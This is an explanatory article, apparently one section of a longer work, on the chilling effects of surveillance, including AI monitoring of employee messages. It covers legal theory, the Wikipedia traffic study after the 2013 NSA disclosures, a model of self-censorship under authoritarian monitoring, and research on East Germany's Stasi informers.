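# Chilling Effects of AI Monitoring on Dissent, Error Reporting and Experimentation

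## What a chilling effect is and what AI changes about monitoring

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful or valuable behaviour because they fear that someone will observe, judge or punish them. They may avoid voicing a political opinion, complaining to a regulator, admitting an engineering mistake or trying a method that might fail. Lawyers coined the term, but psychologists and communication researchers now study the effect where no law is at issue, among people who know that a government, an employer or acquaintances can see what they do.

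Monitoring is the systematic recording or review of what people do, and is usually called surveillance when a state does it. In AI monitoring, software reads, searches, scores or interprets the records, with or without a human reviewer. Organisations often have good reasons to monitor, such as preventing theft, fraud and harassment, but the fear that deters people from stealing may also deter them from giving warnings.

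The term "chilling effect" comes from American law. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) traces it to a 1951 article by the legal scholar Paul Freund and to Supreme Court decisions of the 1950s and 1960s that struck down overreaching anti-communist statutes. In 1964 the Court applied the idea to libel. Justice William Brennan wrote that if critics of officials had to guarantee the truth of every factual claim, they would hold back even true statements and "steer far wider of the unlawful zone".

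### Deterrence and chill under the same rule

A technology company might forbid its staff to disclose confidential information and review their messages to enforce the rule. If fear of discovery makes an employee drop a plan to sell chip designs to a competitor, that is deterrence, because the rule is meant to prevent such wrongdoing. The same fear has a chilling effect when it stops a colleague from sending a regulator the results of a safety test that a product failed before the company shipped it. Neither employee sends anything, so a fall in outgoing documents cannot show how much deterrence the rule has produced and how much of a chilling effect.

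Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), on which most later legal writing about chilling effects rests, distinguishes "benign deterrence", the prevention of wrongdoing, from "invidious chilling", the loss of constitutionally protected speech. But whether conduct is lawful is only a rough guide to its value. Penney grants that some lawful conduct is undesirable, and that a rule can silence some people while freeing others to speak. For example, a law against online harassment may make the targets of harassment more willing to take part. Similarly, an employer who reads messages to catch a bully may lose some candid talk and gain some from the bully's targets.

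### Why people hold back

Schauer's explanation is legal uncertainty. Courts make mistakes and statutes have blurred edges, so people who believe that their conduct is legal must still reckon with a judge who thinks otherwise. One can write the choice as an inequality. Let b be what the speaker expects to gain by speaking, q the chance that someone brings a case, D the cost of a defence, p the chance of losing despite having done nothing wrong, and L the penalty. A calculating speaker goes ahead only if

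b > q × (D + p × L)

Suppose the employee with the safety complaint values a clear conscience at $1,000. Complaining carries a 5% chance of a case, which would mean $20,000 in legal fees and a 10% chance of losing and paying a $100,000 penalty. The expected cost of complaining is $1,500, two thirds of it legal fees, so the employee keeps quiet even though the chance of wrongful punishment is only one in 200. The calculation leaves out the accident that the complaint might have prevented, because other people would have suffered it.

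Penney doubts that many people reason this way. Behavioural research suggests that people rarely know the law and often do not weigh costs against benefits, and one meta-analysis of criminal deterrence rated its effects "modest to negligible". Penney instead attributes chilling effects to conformity. People who are unsure how to act look for what others do or approve of, and copy it. In the classic demonstration, from the 1930s, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif asked people in a dark room how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary but appeared to move. People gave widely different answers when alone, but converged on a shared figure when they answered aloud in groups of three. They kept to that figure when they later answered alone.

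On this account, a chilling effect doesn't require anyone to threaten a penalty. Chen (2026), in *Book review*, an assessment of Penney's later book on the subject, gives the example of a bus stop with no marked queue. Standing outside the line is legal, but passengers line up because people who push in risk a scolding. The signs to look for therefore include conformity as well as silence, since frightened people also produce agreeable speech, and an office full of cheerful messages could be badly chilled.

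The evidence for conformity is uneven. Penney relies partly on experiments in which pictures of watching eyes made people behave better, but acknowledges that newer reviews cast doubt on the effect in some settings. The case against deterrence comes mostly from research on crime, where offenders may not know the rule they are breaking. An employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement, and whose manager can fire them within a week, seems much closer to the calculating person Schauer described.

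Penney's own comparison doesn't decide between the two accounts either. In an online survey, Penney asked people how they would respond to a new statute on internet speech, to monitoring by a government or an internet company, and to a legal threat addressed to them personally. Reported chilling rose in that order, and Penney plots the rise as a "chilling effects curve" against the degree of personalisation. But a personal threat also raises the chance of punishment, so Schauer's inequality predicts the same order. The shape of the curve adds little, since a quadratic can pass through any three points. Penney still accepts that deterrence plays a role where surveillance or enforcement singles people out, and a mixture of the two accounts seems most plausible for a workplace.

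The disagreement matters most for remedies. If people keep quiet because they fear an uncertain penalty, a narrower rule and a guarantee against retaliation should get them to speak up again. If they are copying their colleagues, a clearer rule may have little effect until they see someone object without being harmed. Research on psychological safety, a team's shared belief that speaking up will not be punished, is closer to the second view.

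American judges have never settled how much proof of a chill to require. *Chill*, a 2026 article in the Texas Law Review, compares their decisions. In *Laird v. Tatum*, on army surveillance of lawful protest groups, and in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* in 2013, on the interception of foreign communications, the Supreme Court refused to hear people who said that surveillance had silenced them. It reasoned that a "subjective" chill was no substitute for a specific harm. Yet the Court later struck down a California rule that made charities report their large donors to the state, and the dissenting judges objected that the challengers had not had to show any actual burden. The question is difficult partly because the injury consists of things people did not say or do.

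### Five responses and the traces they leave

People who learn that someone is watching can stop, soften what they say, move elsewhere, resist, or carry on as before. The table shows what each response would look like for the employee with the safety complaint.

| Response | What the employee does | Trace in the records | What else could leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Sends nothing | Fewer messages on the subject | Less wrongdoing, or less interest in the subject |
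| Softening | Writes that the test "may merit another look" | As many messages, in milder words | A real change of mind |
| Moving elsewhere | Raises it in person or on a private phone | A fall in the monitored channel and a rise in another, which the employer may not see | A more convenient app |
| Resisting | Fakes routine activity, uses encryption or protests openly | Activity that does not match output; more privacy tools or grievances | Inefficient work, or an unrelated dispute |
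| No change | Sends the complaint | A flat line | Opposite changes that cancel out, or a silence that began before the records did |

The measured size of a chilling effect depends on what researchers count, as a survey after the Cambridge Analytica scandal shows. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that this British political consultancy had harvested data from more than 87 million Facebook profiles. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* (Penney, 2025) reports a survey of more than 2,200 American social media users a few months later. Some 42% had changed their behaviour on Facebook because of the scandal, many in more than one way: 25% censored their own posts, 19% posted less, 19% changed their privacy settings and 10% deleted or deactivated their accounts. Counting posts would have captured the people who posted less or left, and missed those who wrote as often but more carefully. The wording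 of the question also mattered, since 82% said they censored themselves on social media when asked about privacy concerns in general.

Surveys of this kind ask people what they would have done otherwise, which they may not know. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, Penney argued that traffic records avoid this problem because researchers can compare behaviour before and after a known event, as Penney did with Wikipedia page views around the 2013 disclosures about American surveillance. Such records show how much behaviour changed but little about why, and a count of page views or messages cannot show whether people softened what they wrote. If people move to another service, such as a search engine that promises more privacy, they appear to have gone silent unless the researcher also has data from that service.

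### What AI changes

For most of the history of office communication, an employer could learn from staff messages only what someone had time to read. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff who each send 100 messages a day, or 500,000 in total. At ten seconds each, reading them all would take about 1,390 hours, a full day's work for 174 people. Ten reviewers could read 28,800 a day, just under 6%, so a member of staff who wrote one incautious sentence would probably never hear about it from the employer.

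Providers of language models charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. If each message uses 100 tokens, including the instructions to the model and a brief verdict, the company's daily traffic comes to 50 million tokens. Human readers at $20 an hour would cost about $27,800 a day, so the model is cheaper at any price below roughly $555 per million tokens. Providers usually charge far less than that, though prices differ between models and change often. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the model would cost $500 a day, or ten cents per employee, compared with $5.56 per employee for human readers.

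Those sums leave out the model's mistakes. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in a hundred, it produces 5,000 false alarms a day, an average of one per employee. Checking them at a minute each would take about ten full-time reviewers. Even at one error in a thousand, the average employee would be wrongly flagged every ten working days. Like the courts in Schauer's account, the model is fallible, but it handles far more cases, and employees get no hearing unless the employer provides one.

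In the interview with Hendrix, Penney named four conditions that strengthen a chilling effect: observation, uncertainty, personalisation, and the power of whoever is watching. Employers had power over their staff long before AI, which mainly changes the other three conditions.

Software expands observation because it can cover everything, including old messages. The company in the example accumulates about 125 million messages in a working year. Nobody would spend 347,000 hours rereading them to answer a new question, but at the assumed price a model could do it for $125,000, and for much less if a keyword search first reduced the number of messages. New managers can therefore judge a remark that was harmless under their predecessors, so a cautious writer has to guess at the standards of future managers. Penney told Hendrix that politically engaged students already keep their opinions offline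 because records are permanent and they want to protect their future jobs and relationships.

Personalisation grows because software can attach a name or a motive to a record that had neither. Penney's 2025 account describes how, in August 2020, dozens of New York police officers surrounded the apartment of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist, over the use of a megaphone at a protest months earlier. Video showed officers with a facial identification report that included a photograph from Ingram's Instagram account. The police department later confirmed that it had used facial recognition but gave no details; Penney infers that the software came from Clearview AI, a company that matches faces against billions of images copied from social media. The charges did not stand, but Ingram has since toned down the protesting and declined a job that had seemed ideal. A single case cannot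 establish how common such reactions are, but it does show how police can get from a face in a crowd to a name and address. In an office, software can similarly go beyond what a message says and predict what its author may be about to do, for instance by labelling a run of irritated messages as the sign of a future leaker.

AI monitoring increases uncertainty because staff cannot see the criteria. Burger King announced in 2026 that a chatbot in its workers' headsets would track whether cashiers say please and thank you. Cashiers may find that irksome, but they know how to comply. If the AI is instead told to flag "disloyalty", staff don't know what to avoid, and the employer can reword the instruction overnight without telling them. Both rival theories imply that this strengthens the chilling effect. Schauer's speaker, who weighs the risks of speaking, faces a vaguer rule, and Penney's conformist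 has more reason to copy the least controversial colleague.

However, AI monitoring can reduce the number of private remarks that people read. Ten reviewers who sample at random see 28,800 messages a day, nearly all of them innocent, while the same ten would see about 5,000 if they reviewed only the messages a model flags. Whether staff find that reassuring is an empirical question, and it probably depends on what happens to the people whose messages are flagged.

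### How common workplace monitoring is

Many surveys of monitoring software come from its vendors, who have an interest in high numbers. A 2022 New York Times investigation, cited in Scientific American's 2026 overview *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, provides a more reliable figure. It found that eight of the ten largest private employers in the United States tracked the productivity of individual workers, often in real time. The eight included Amazon, United Parcel Service and UnitedHealth Group. Because the figure counts very large companies, it does not show what share of all employees are monitored, and it provides little evidence about Europe, where privacy law is stricter.

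It also measures something narrower than the company in the worked example does. Amazon's warehouses, for instance, track many workers through handheld scanners, badge swipes and workstation software, which reveal pace and location but not opinions. Software that reads what employees write to each other bears more directly on dissent. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, told the broadcaster CNBC that it has "a chilling effect on what people are saying in the workplace", though this is an informed judgement, not a measurement. Before the current generation of chatbots existed, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a catalogue of 21 risks compiled largely at the AI company DeepMind, included "illegitimate surveillance and censorship" among the malicious uses of such models.

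## Internet use after the 2013 disclosures of NSA surveillance

On 6 June 2013 the Guardian and the Washington Post published the first stories based on classified documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications. The first stories described the agency's collection of phone records and PRISM, a programme that gathered data from nine American internet companies. Later stories covered emails, online chats and browsing histories. The surveillance had gone on for years without most people knowing about it. If learning of it made them more cautious, their online reading and searching should have changed in June 2013.

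Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for a change in Wikipedia traffic after the 2013 disclosures. Reading Wikipedia is legal, so a drop caused by fear of surveillance would be a chilling effect rather than deterrence of illegal activity.

### The articles and the raters

Penney took topics from a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Forty-eight keywords in the list's terrorism category had matching articles on the English Wikipedia. Topics such as "car bomb" and "dirty bomb" might well make a reader nervous, but others such as "Nigeria" and "nationalism" probably would not. The 48 articles drew about 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. These counts measure page loads, not people, and do not show readers' countries.

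Penney recruited 415 raters through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to check how sensitive the topics were. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 on four questions. The average was 1.95 for the likelihood of getting into trouble with the government for reading about the topic, 2.01 for its sensitivity, and 2.00 for the likelihood of deleting the browser history afterwards. The highest average, 2.62, was for the likelihood of avoiding the topic if the raters knew that the government was monitoring people online. Penney infers that people avoid such topics more because they dislike being tracked or labelled than because they fear prosecution. But the last question was hypothetical, and all four averages are below the scale's midpoint of 3.

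Average monthly views fell from 2,775,709 before June 2013 to 2,249,095 afterwards, or by about 19%.

### Separating a sudden drop from a change in trend

A comparison of averages can mislead. If readership had been sliding steadily since 2012, the later average would be lower even if nothing had happened in June 2013. Penney therefore used interrupted time-series regression, which fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

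Y = β0 + β1 × time + β2 × after + β3 × months since + error

Y is the number of views in a month. "Time" counts months from January 2012, so May 2013 is month 17. "After" and "Months since" are both 0 through May 2013. From June, "After" is 1 and "Months since" counts up from 1. β0 is the starting level, and β1 is the monthly growth before the disclosures. β2 measures a sudden drop or jump, and β3 measures the change in monthly growth.

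For 47 of the articles, the estimates were 2,289,153 for β0, 41,421 for β1, −693,617 for β2 and −67,513 for β3. The table shows the number of views, in millions, that these estimates give for each of three months.

| Month | If the old trend had continued | Sudden drop | Change in trend | Fitted views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | 2.99 | 0 | 0 | 2.99 |
| June 2013 | 3.03 | −0.69 | −0.07 | 2.27 |
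| August 2014 | 3.61 | −0.69 | −1.01 | 1.91 |

Penney's estimates show both a sudden drop in readership (β2) and a change in its trend (β3), from growth of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000. If the disclosures had caused only the drop, readership would have kept growing from a lower level, and if they had changed only the trend, the gap between actual and expected readership would have opened gradually. The size of that gap in August 2014 depends on the assumption that readership would otherwise have kept growing for another 15 months, to a level a quarter above the actual figure for May 2013.

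The omitted article, on Hamas, drew 928,533 views in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, both months when Hamas and Israel were at war, compared with an average of 71,912 in other months. Leaving it out is reasonable because the spike in July 2014, the second-last month of the data, tilts the whole trend line after the disclosures upwards. But when the article is included, the change in trend is no longer statistically significant, so the evidence for a lasting effect depends on excluding it.

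### Where the 20 and 30 percent figures come from

The news site Common Dreams (2016) reported a fall of 20%. This matches the 19.5% that Penney reports from comparing averages, although the printed averages give 19.0%. An early version of Penney's article, quoted in Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*, also gave 20% for the sudden drop with Hamas excluded. The published version gives just under 25%.

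Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), an announcement by the Toronto institute where Penney was a fellow, put the drop in views at nearly 30%, as did The Washington Times (2016). That figure probably comes from the monthly totals. According to a Reuters report quoted by Common Dreams, views rose to 3.0 million just before the disclosures and then fell to 2.2 million, a drop of 27%. Reuters also gave 2.2 million as the low point of the previous 16 months, so views had already been that low before the disclosures. The regression on all 48 articles gives a larger drop, equal to 34% of the views in May.

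These figures don't account for changes elsewhere on Wikipedia. Penney ran the same regression on several comparison groups and narrowed the terrorism group to 30 of its more sensitive articles. The p-value in the table is the probability of an estimate at least that large if there had been no real change. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Group | Sudden drop in June 2013 | p-value |
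|---|---|---|
| 30 terrorism articles | 26% | below 0.001 |
| 23 articles on domestic security | 19% | 0.010 |
| All English Wikipedia | 15% | below 0.001 |
| 26 very popular articles | 7% | 0.53 |
| 34 articles on infrastructure | 2% | 0.77 |

Traffic to the terrorism articles thus fell by 24 percentage points relative to the infrastructure articles, 11 relative to Wikipedia as a whole and only 7 relative to the domestic security articles. Penney calls the domestic security drop insignificant in the text, but the paper's appendix gives a p-value of 0.010. The drop does shrink to 7% and lose significance after a correction for autocorrelation, the tendency of each month's traffic to resemble the previous month's, while the terrorism drop stays at 25%. Penney subtracts the general fall in traffic to get an effect of roughly 10%, which is a fairer summary than either of the press figures.

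### Other explanations for the fall

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, submitted Penney's analysis as evidence in a lawsuit against the NSA, and the Justice Department asked Alan Salzberg, a statistical consultant, to examine it. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, Salzberg (2019) reported that 35 of the 48 articles had their highest monthly readership before May 2013, and 11 more had theirs after the disclosures. Excluding the article on Hamas, total views of the other 47 peaked in April.

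Counting peaks is a weak test, because one news event can decide an article's best month, and a chilling effect only means that readership is lower than it would otherwise have been. Salzberg also complained that only half the months lie within the regression's 95% confidence band, but such a band normally shows how uncertain the line's position is, not how far individual months scatter around it. More seriously, the regression tests for a break only in the month the researcher chooses. If news drove readership up in April and interest had faded by June, the regression could still show a sudden drop in June.

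On 15 April 2013 two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon, and two days later ammonium nitrate blew up at a fertiliser plant in Texas. The Wikipedia article on ammonium nitrate drew 138,363 views that month, compared with an average of 49,316 in March and May. In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, Penney (2019) reported the trends for the four most sensitive articles, which covered improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate. Views of each trended upward before June and downward after it, even with the April spike for ammonium nitrate smoothed out. Penney also compared models that placed the change in trend in March, April, May or June by how well each predicted months left out of the fit, and argued that the comparison disproved the claim that the Boston bombing explained the change.

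However, people would also consult these four articles after a bombing, so fading interest would produce much the same pattern as fear. Sensitivity makes little difference elsewhere in the data. The drop from the regression's estimate for May was 26% for the 30 more sensitive articles and 23% for all 47.

The time of year may matter too. Salzberg points to a dip in the summer of 2012, and many students stop writing essays in June. The equation has no term for the season, and the data include only one June before the disclosures. Subtracting the fall across all of Wikipedia corrects for a summer dip that affects every subject equally, but not for one that is steeper for politics and war.

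The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker than the evidence for a drop. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, notes that the article counts omit views on mobile devices, which readers were increasingly using at the time. That shift alone would produce a gradual decline in the counts, although counts for the infrastructure articles also omit mobile views and show no change of trend in June 2013. Lawfare's *Mining Big Data for Public Opinion on NSA* found that Google searches about the agency spiked after the disclosures and soon tailed off, to 19 on a scale of 0 to 100. Yet the estimated loss of Wikipedia views more than doubled between June 2013 and August 2014. People may stay wary after they stop looking up the NSA, but it is harder to explain why they would become steadily warier.

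Salzberg also extended the series with data from July 2015 to November 2018 and found no long-term decline from the level before June 2013. The later data come from a different source, so the comparison is rough, but they are evidence against a permanent chilling effect. They are more informative than a rerun of the original months, which cannot show whether readers were reacting to Snowden or to Boston. *Chilling effect resulting from mass surveillance* (2021), a blog post, attempts such a rerun as an exercise from Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*. Reruns can still catch errors, and Salzberg found that two articles had identical counts in 30 of the 32 months, apparently because of a copying mistake, though this barely affected the results.

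### Google searches

Comparing countries and types of search is another way to separate the effect of fear from that of fading news. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) used Google Trends, a public index of search volume, to follow 282 search terms in eleven countries. Independent raters scored the terms for several kinds of sensitivity, and popular searches served as a comparison. Penney's 2016 article reports a 5% fall in privacy-sensitive searches, citing a working paper. Penney (2018), in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, reports a 4% fall, citing the version that Marthews and Tucker published in 2017.

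StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, described a slight decrease in searches that might interest the government, in the United States but not elsewhere, while overall search volume kept growing. It called a headline saying that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words a wild exaggeration. Priceonomics adds that Americans did not cut back on personally embarrassing searches, such as "escorts", although users abroad did. The American pattern is consistent with worry about the government in particular, since a general loss of trust in Google should have reduced embarrassing searches too. Still, many of the terms come from the same Homeland Security list that Penney used, so interest in terrorism after Boston could explain part of the fall. The data also end in December 2013 and do not include people who switched to another search engine.

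Two studies that Penney summarises found less of a chilling effect. Sören Preibusch looked at searches on Microsoft's Bing and at the use of Tor, a browser that conceals its users' identity, from May 2013 to January 2014. Users changed their behaviour immediately after the disclosures, but the change "faded quickly". In a 2013 experiment, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little sign that the risk of embarrassing exposure online made people conform. The experiment concerned reputation, not state surveillance, and participants chose whether to accept publicity, so it has limited bearing on the effects of NSA surveillance. Preibusch's result is more relevant, and suggests that a measurable chill may last only weeks or months.

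### A reminder of surveillance, and what people say they would do

Experiments avoid the problem of coinciding news because the researcher decides who is reminded of surveillance. *Under Surveillance* (2016), by Elizabeth Stoycheff of Wayne State University, tested the "spiral of silence", the theory that people keep quiet when they believe that most others disagree with them. Its 255 participants saw a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes against the Islamic State in Iraq, according to *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, a report in the electronics magazine Elektor. The reminder was a terms of agreement notice warning that the government might intercept their online activity.

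The effect depended on what participants thought of surveillance. Those who supported it became more willing to speak when they believed the majority agreed with them, and less willing when they believed they were in the minority. Those who merely tolerated it reacted the same way, but less strongly. Elektor describes the spiral of silence as applying only to these two groups, which made up most of the sample. Counting comments could miss this effect entirely, because extra agreement would offset the lost objections. The result fits Penney's later theory of conformity better than a simple fear of punishment, since that fear should affect supporters of surveillance least. But it rests on what people said they would do about one invented post, and the modest sample was divided by attitude.

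Penney's 2017 survey of more than 1,200 American internet users also relied on stated intentions. Penney's 2018 declaration reports that if respondents knew the government might be monitoring them, 78% would be more careful about what they searched for, 62% would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online, and 60% would be less likely to share things they had created. People who had followed news about the NSA reported stronger chilling effects. Respondents expected to react more strongly to a personal legal threat than to surveillance, and more strongly to surveillance than to a new statute.

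Surveys of what people had already done give lower numbers. In the winter of 2014–15, the Pew Research Center found that 25% of Americans who had heard of the surveillance programmes had changed their use of technology at least somewhat. PEN American Center, a writers' organisation that campaigns for free expression, surveyed 520 American writers in October 2013 and found that 16% had refrained from searches or websites that might look suspicious, and 28% had curtailed or avoided certain online activities. Penney cites both surveys to support the Wikipedia results.

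These percentages are shares of people, whereas the traffic studies count views and searches, so the two do not necessarily conflict. If 78% of readers each skipped one sensitive page in eight, views would fall by about 10%. People also tend to overstate their concern for privacy when asked. The survey figures are better evidence of which threats worry people most than of how much reading or speech is lost.

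### Why the courts were not persuaded

A federal court in the United States hears a claim only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court thought that the chilling effect on the plaintiffs might come from a belief that the army should not be watching civilians, or from fear that it would one day misuse its data. The Court did not count either as an injury that gives standing.

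The Supreme Court decided *Clapper v. Amnesty International* in February 2013, less than four months before Snowden's documents appeared. The plaintiffs had spent money to keep their conversations away from the NSA but could not prove that the agency would intercept them. A majority of five justices held that the threatened injury had to be "certainly impending" and called the costs self-inflicted. They reasoned that if such costs counted, anyone could obtain standing by paying for a precaution against a feared harm. The legal scholar Neil Richards has argued that such an injury is difficult to prove because only the government knows whom it is watching.

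Legal scholars also doubted the evidence. Penney recalls that even Schauer had called the behavioural assumptions behind chilling effects "most likely unprovable". The Wikipedia study was partly an attempt to give judges more objective evidence than a plaintiff's account of being afraid.

The Wikimedia Foundation's lawsuit challenged Upstream, an NSA programme that taps the cables and switches carrying internet traffic. A district court dismissed the case in 2015. An appeals court revived Wikimedia's claim in 2017, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The district court ruled against Wikimedia again in December 2019 because, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency*, the foundation had not produced enough evidence that the NSA was monitoring its communications.

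On the second appeal, Diaz (2021) wrote for the court in *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency/Central Security Service* that the district court had wrongly granted summary judgment on standing. The case still ended because continuing it risked exposing state secrets. According to *Wikimedia Foundation v. NSA/CSS*, a summary by the legal database Midpage, the court also rejected declining readership as a separate basis for standing because it considered the claim speculative.

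The traffic data weaken one ground for scepticism, since a fall in page views is not a subjective feeling. But standing requires a link to a particular defendant and programme, which the data do not provide. Salzberg pointed out that any reaction by readers in June 2013 was to a mixture of stories about PRISM, phone records and British surveillance, and that no regression on monthly totals can isolate the part due to Upstream.

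## State surveillance and political dissent

Americans who looked up car bombs on Wikipedia in 2013 ran very little risk of punishment, but people in a dictatorship can lose their jobs or go to prison for dissent, which is expressing disagreement with those who hold power over them. Many resort to self-censorship, saying less than they want to, or something milder, to avoid the consequences. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) treats self-censorship as a calculated choice and works out how surveillance should affect it. The paper's model is meant to cover employers and social media platforms as well as governments.

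### A model of self-censorship

Each person in the model has a level of desired dissent, d, between 0 and 1, which is how strongly they would criticise the authority if it could not punish them. Each also has a boldness, B, which measures how much they care about speaking as they wish compared with avoiding punishment. They choose how much dissent to express, a, from 0 to d.

The authority has a tolerance, T, which is the highest level of dissent that it lets pass, and a severity, S, which sets the size of its penalties. Its surveillance, v, runs from 0 to 1. The chance that it notices a statement is

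v + (1 − v) × a

Without surveillance, the authority still notices half of all statements at a dissent level of 0.5, because loud dissent attracts attention. At v = 1, it notices every statement.

The person's payoff is

B × (1 − d + a) − punishment

The first part is largest when people say exactly what they want (a = d), and it shrinks as they hold back. The punishment is zero if the authority tolerates the statement or fails to notice it. Otherwise it can be uniform or proportional. A uniform punishment is S for every offence, as when a government withdraws press access from any reporter it considers hostile. A proportional punishment is S × (a − T), so it grows with the offence, like a speeding fine.

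People whose desired dissent is no higher than T comply without giving anything up. Everyone else has to choose between self-censorship and defiance (saying what they want despite the risk).

Under a uniform punishment, the sensible options are to stop at T or to go all the way to d. Halfway is never best, because the penalty is the same size for any offence and the payoff changes at a constant rate above T. Speaking out is worth B × (d − T) more than stopping at T, so a person defies the authority if

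B × (d − T) > S × (v + (1 − v) × d)

Suppose T is 0.2, S is 1 and B is 2. Without surveillance, people defy the authority if their desired dissent is above 0.4. That threshold rises to 0.6 when v is 0.5, and to 0.7 when v is 1. More surveillance therefore makes moderate critics reduce their dissent to 0.2, while the most radical critics still express all the dissent they desire.

Proportional punishment gives people a reason to soften what they say. A stronger statement raises both the chance that the authority notices and the penalty if it does, so the expected punishment rises faster and faster. The best level of dissent is the point where saying slightly more would add as much expected punishment as satisfaction:

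a = ½ × [T + (B − v × S) ÷ ((1 − v) × S)]

The person says everything they want to if the formula gives more than d, and stops at T if it gives less than T. The table shows what two people would say as surveillance rises, with T fixed at 0.2 and S at 1. Both have a desired dissent of 0.9, which might stand for calling on the government to resign. On the same scale, 0.5 might be an accusation against a local official and 0.2 a joke about shortages.

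| Surveillance (v) | Expressed dissent if boldness is 0.8 | Expressed dissent if boldness is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

As surveillance increases, the less bold person goes from accusing an official to joking about shortages, but the bolder one speaks up more. Raising the surveillance level v from 0 to 0.5 increases the chance that the authority notices a mild statement (0.3) from 30% to 65%, but the chance for a stronger one (0.7) rises only from 70% to 85%. Toning down a statement therefore protects people less than before, and someone willing to take any risk may as well say what they think. Daymude and colleagues write that self-censorship increases with surveillance, but under proportional punishment their formula implies this only for people whose boldness is lower than the severity of punishment.

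When surveillance is perfect, the authority notices a mild offence as surely as a serious one. If punishment is also proportional to the offence, each extra unit of dissent above T brings a benefit of B, which represents the person's boldness, and a guaranteed penalty of S. Dissent above T is then worth it only if B is at least as large as S, so whether people defy the authority depends on their boldness and not on how strongly they disagree with it. Under a uniform punishment, the strength of their disagreement, d, still matters, because people speak out if d is greater than T + S ÷ B.

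### How an authority might adapt

The authority in the model wants to minimize both dissent and punishment. It can always do this by tolerating no dissent, watching everything and threatening a penalty so severe that nobody dissents and the threat never has to be carried out.

Few governments could introduce such a policy overnight. Daymude and colleagues therefore simulated an authority that starts with moderate settings, changes one of them slightly at random in each round, and keeps the change unless it leaves the authority worse off. In one run with 100,000 people and uniform punishment, the authority first became more tolerant, because punishing nearly everyone was too great a burden. It then gradually lowered its tolerance while increasing surveillance and severity. Most critics gave up little by little, and the authority punished the rest more harshly once few were left. In runs with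 a bold enough population, the authority usually kept tolerating almost all dissent until the simulation ended.

Daymude and colleagues conclude that early resistance can keep an authority from becoming more repressive. They cite Green Dam, filtering software that China planned to introduce in 2009, and Recall, a Microsoft feature that critics considered invasive. Public protest delayed both, but they later returned in modified forms.

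The simulated authority pays nothing for surveillance, which makes total surveillance look more attractive than it was for most of history. East Germany's secret police, for example, had about 85,000 regular employees in the 1980s. Assuming free surveillance is more realistic for software that reads messages at a few cents per person. The simulated authority also gains nothing from hearing criticism, whereas real governments may depend on it to learn about corrupt officials or failing factories.

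### Examples that fit and examples that do not

Nobody has tested the model directly. According to *Boldness is key to avoiding self-censorship, model shows*, an announcement by the Santa Fe Institute, with which Forrest is affiliated, researchers cannot predict what people would have said if no authority existed. Daymude and colleagues instead offer illustrations, including the drop in Wikipedia views after the 2013 disclosures. Another is Hong Kong, where Twitter users deleted or restricted their accounts, removed old posts and moved away from sensitive topics after a new national security law. The model predicts this response, but the law lowered the authorities' tolerance and raised the penalties at the same time, so the case is weak evidence about the effects of surveillance. People would also have acted in much the same way if they had simply copied their cautious neighbours.

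Some research on censorship fits the model less well. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) describes a study by Pan and Siegel of online activists in Saudi Arabia. Activists whom the state had imprisoned or tortured criticised it less after their release, which is consistent with the model. But Google searches for their names rose after the arrests became known, and their followers became more hostile to the government. In the model, punishing one person cannot make another angrier, because desired dissent never changes.

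Karpa and colleagues also summarise work by King and co-authors, who found that Chinese censors leave much criticism online and concentrate on posts that could lead to collective action. Censors may leave up a furious complaint about an official but remove a polite invitation to a gathering. A single scale from mild to strong dissent cannot represent this policy, and people who live under it may learn to avoid organising without becoming less critical.

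### The Stasi's informers

East Germany is the closest real counterpart to the worked example, in which surveillance rises while everything else stays the same. In the 1980s its secret police, the Ministry for State Security or Stasi, had about 142,000 unofficial informers, or 0.84% of the population. They kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. People the Stasi suspected could lose a promotion or a place at university, and their relatives often got into trouble too.

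Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, studied what happened to people from heavily watched places after the regime fell. They measured surveillance by the share of a county's residents who were informers and actively spied. That share averaged 0.38% and ranged from 0.12% to 1.03%.

The Stasi may have sent more informers to counties that were already unusual, so simply comparing counties across the country would be unreliable. The study therefore compares counties on opposite sides of district borders. East Germany's 15 districts could not make laws, but each district's Stasi office decided how to watch its territory, so neighbouring counties in different districts had the same laws but could have quite different numbers of informers.

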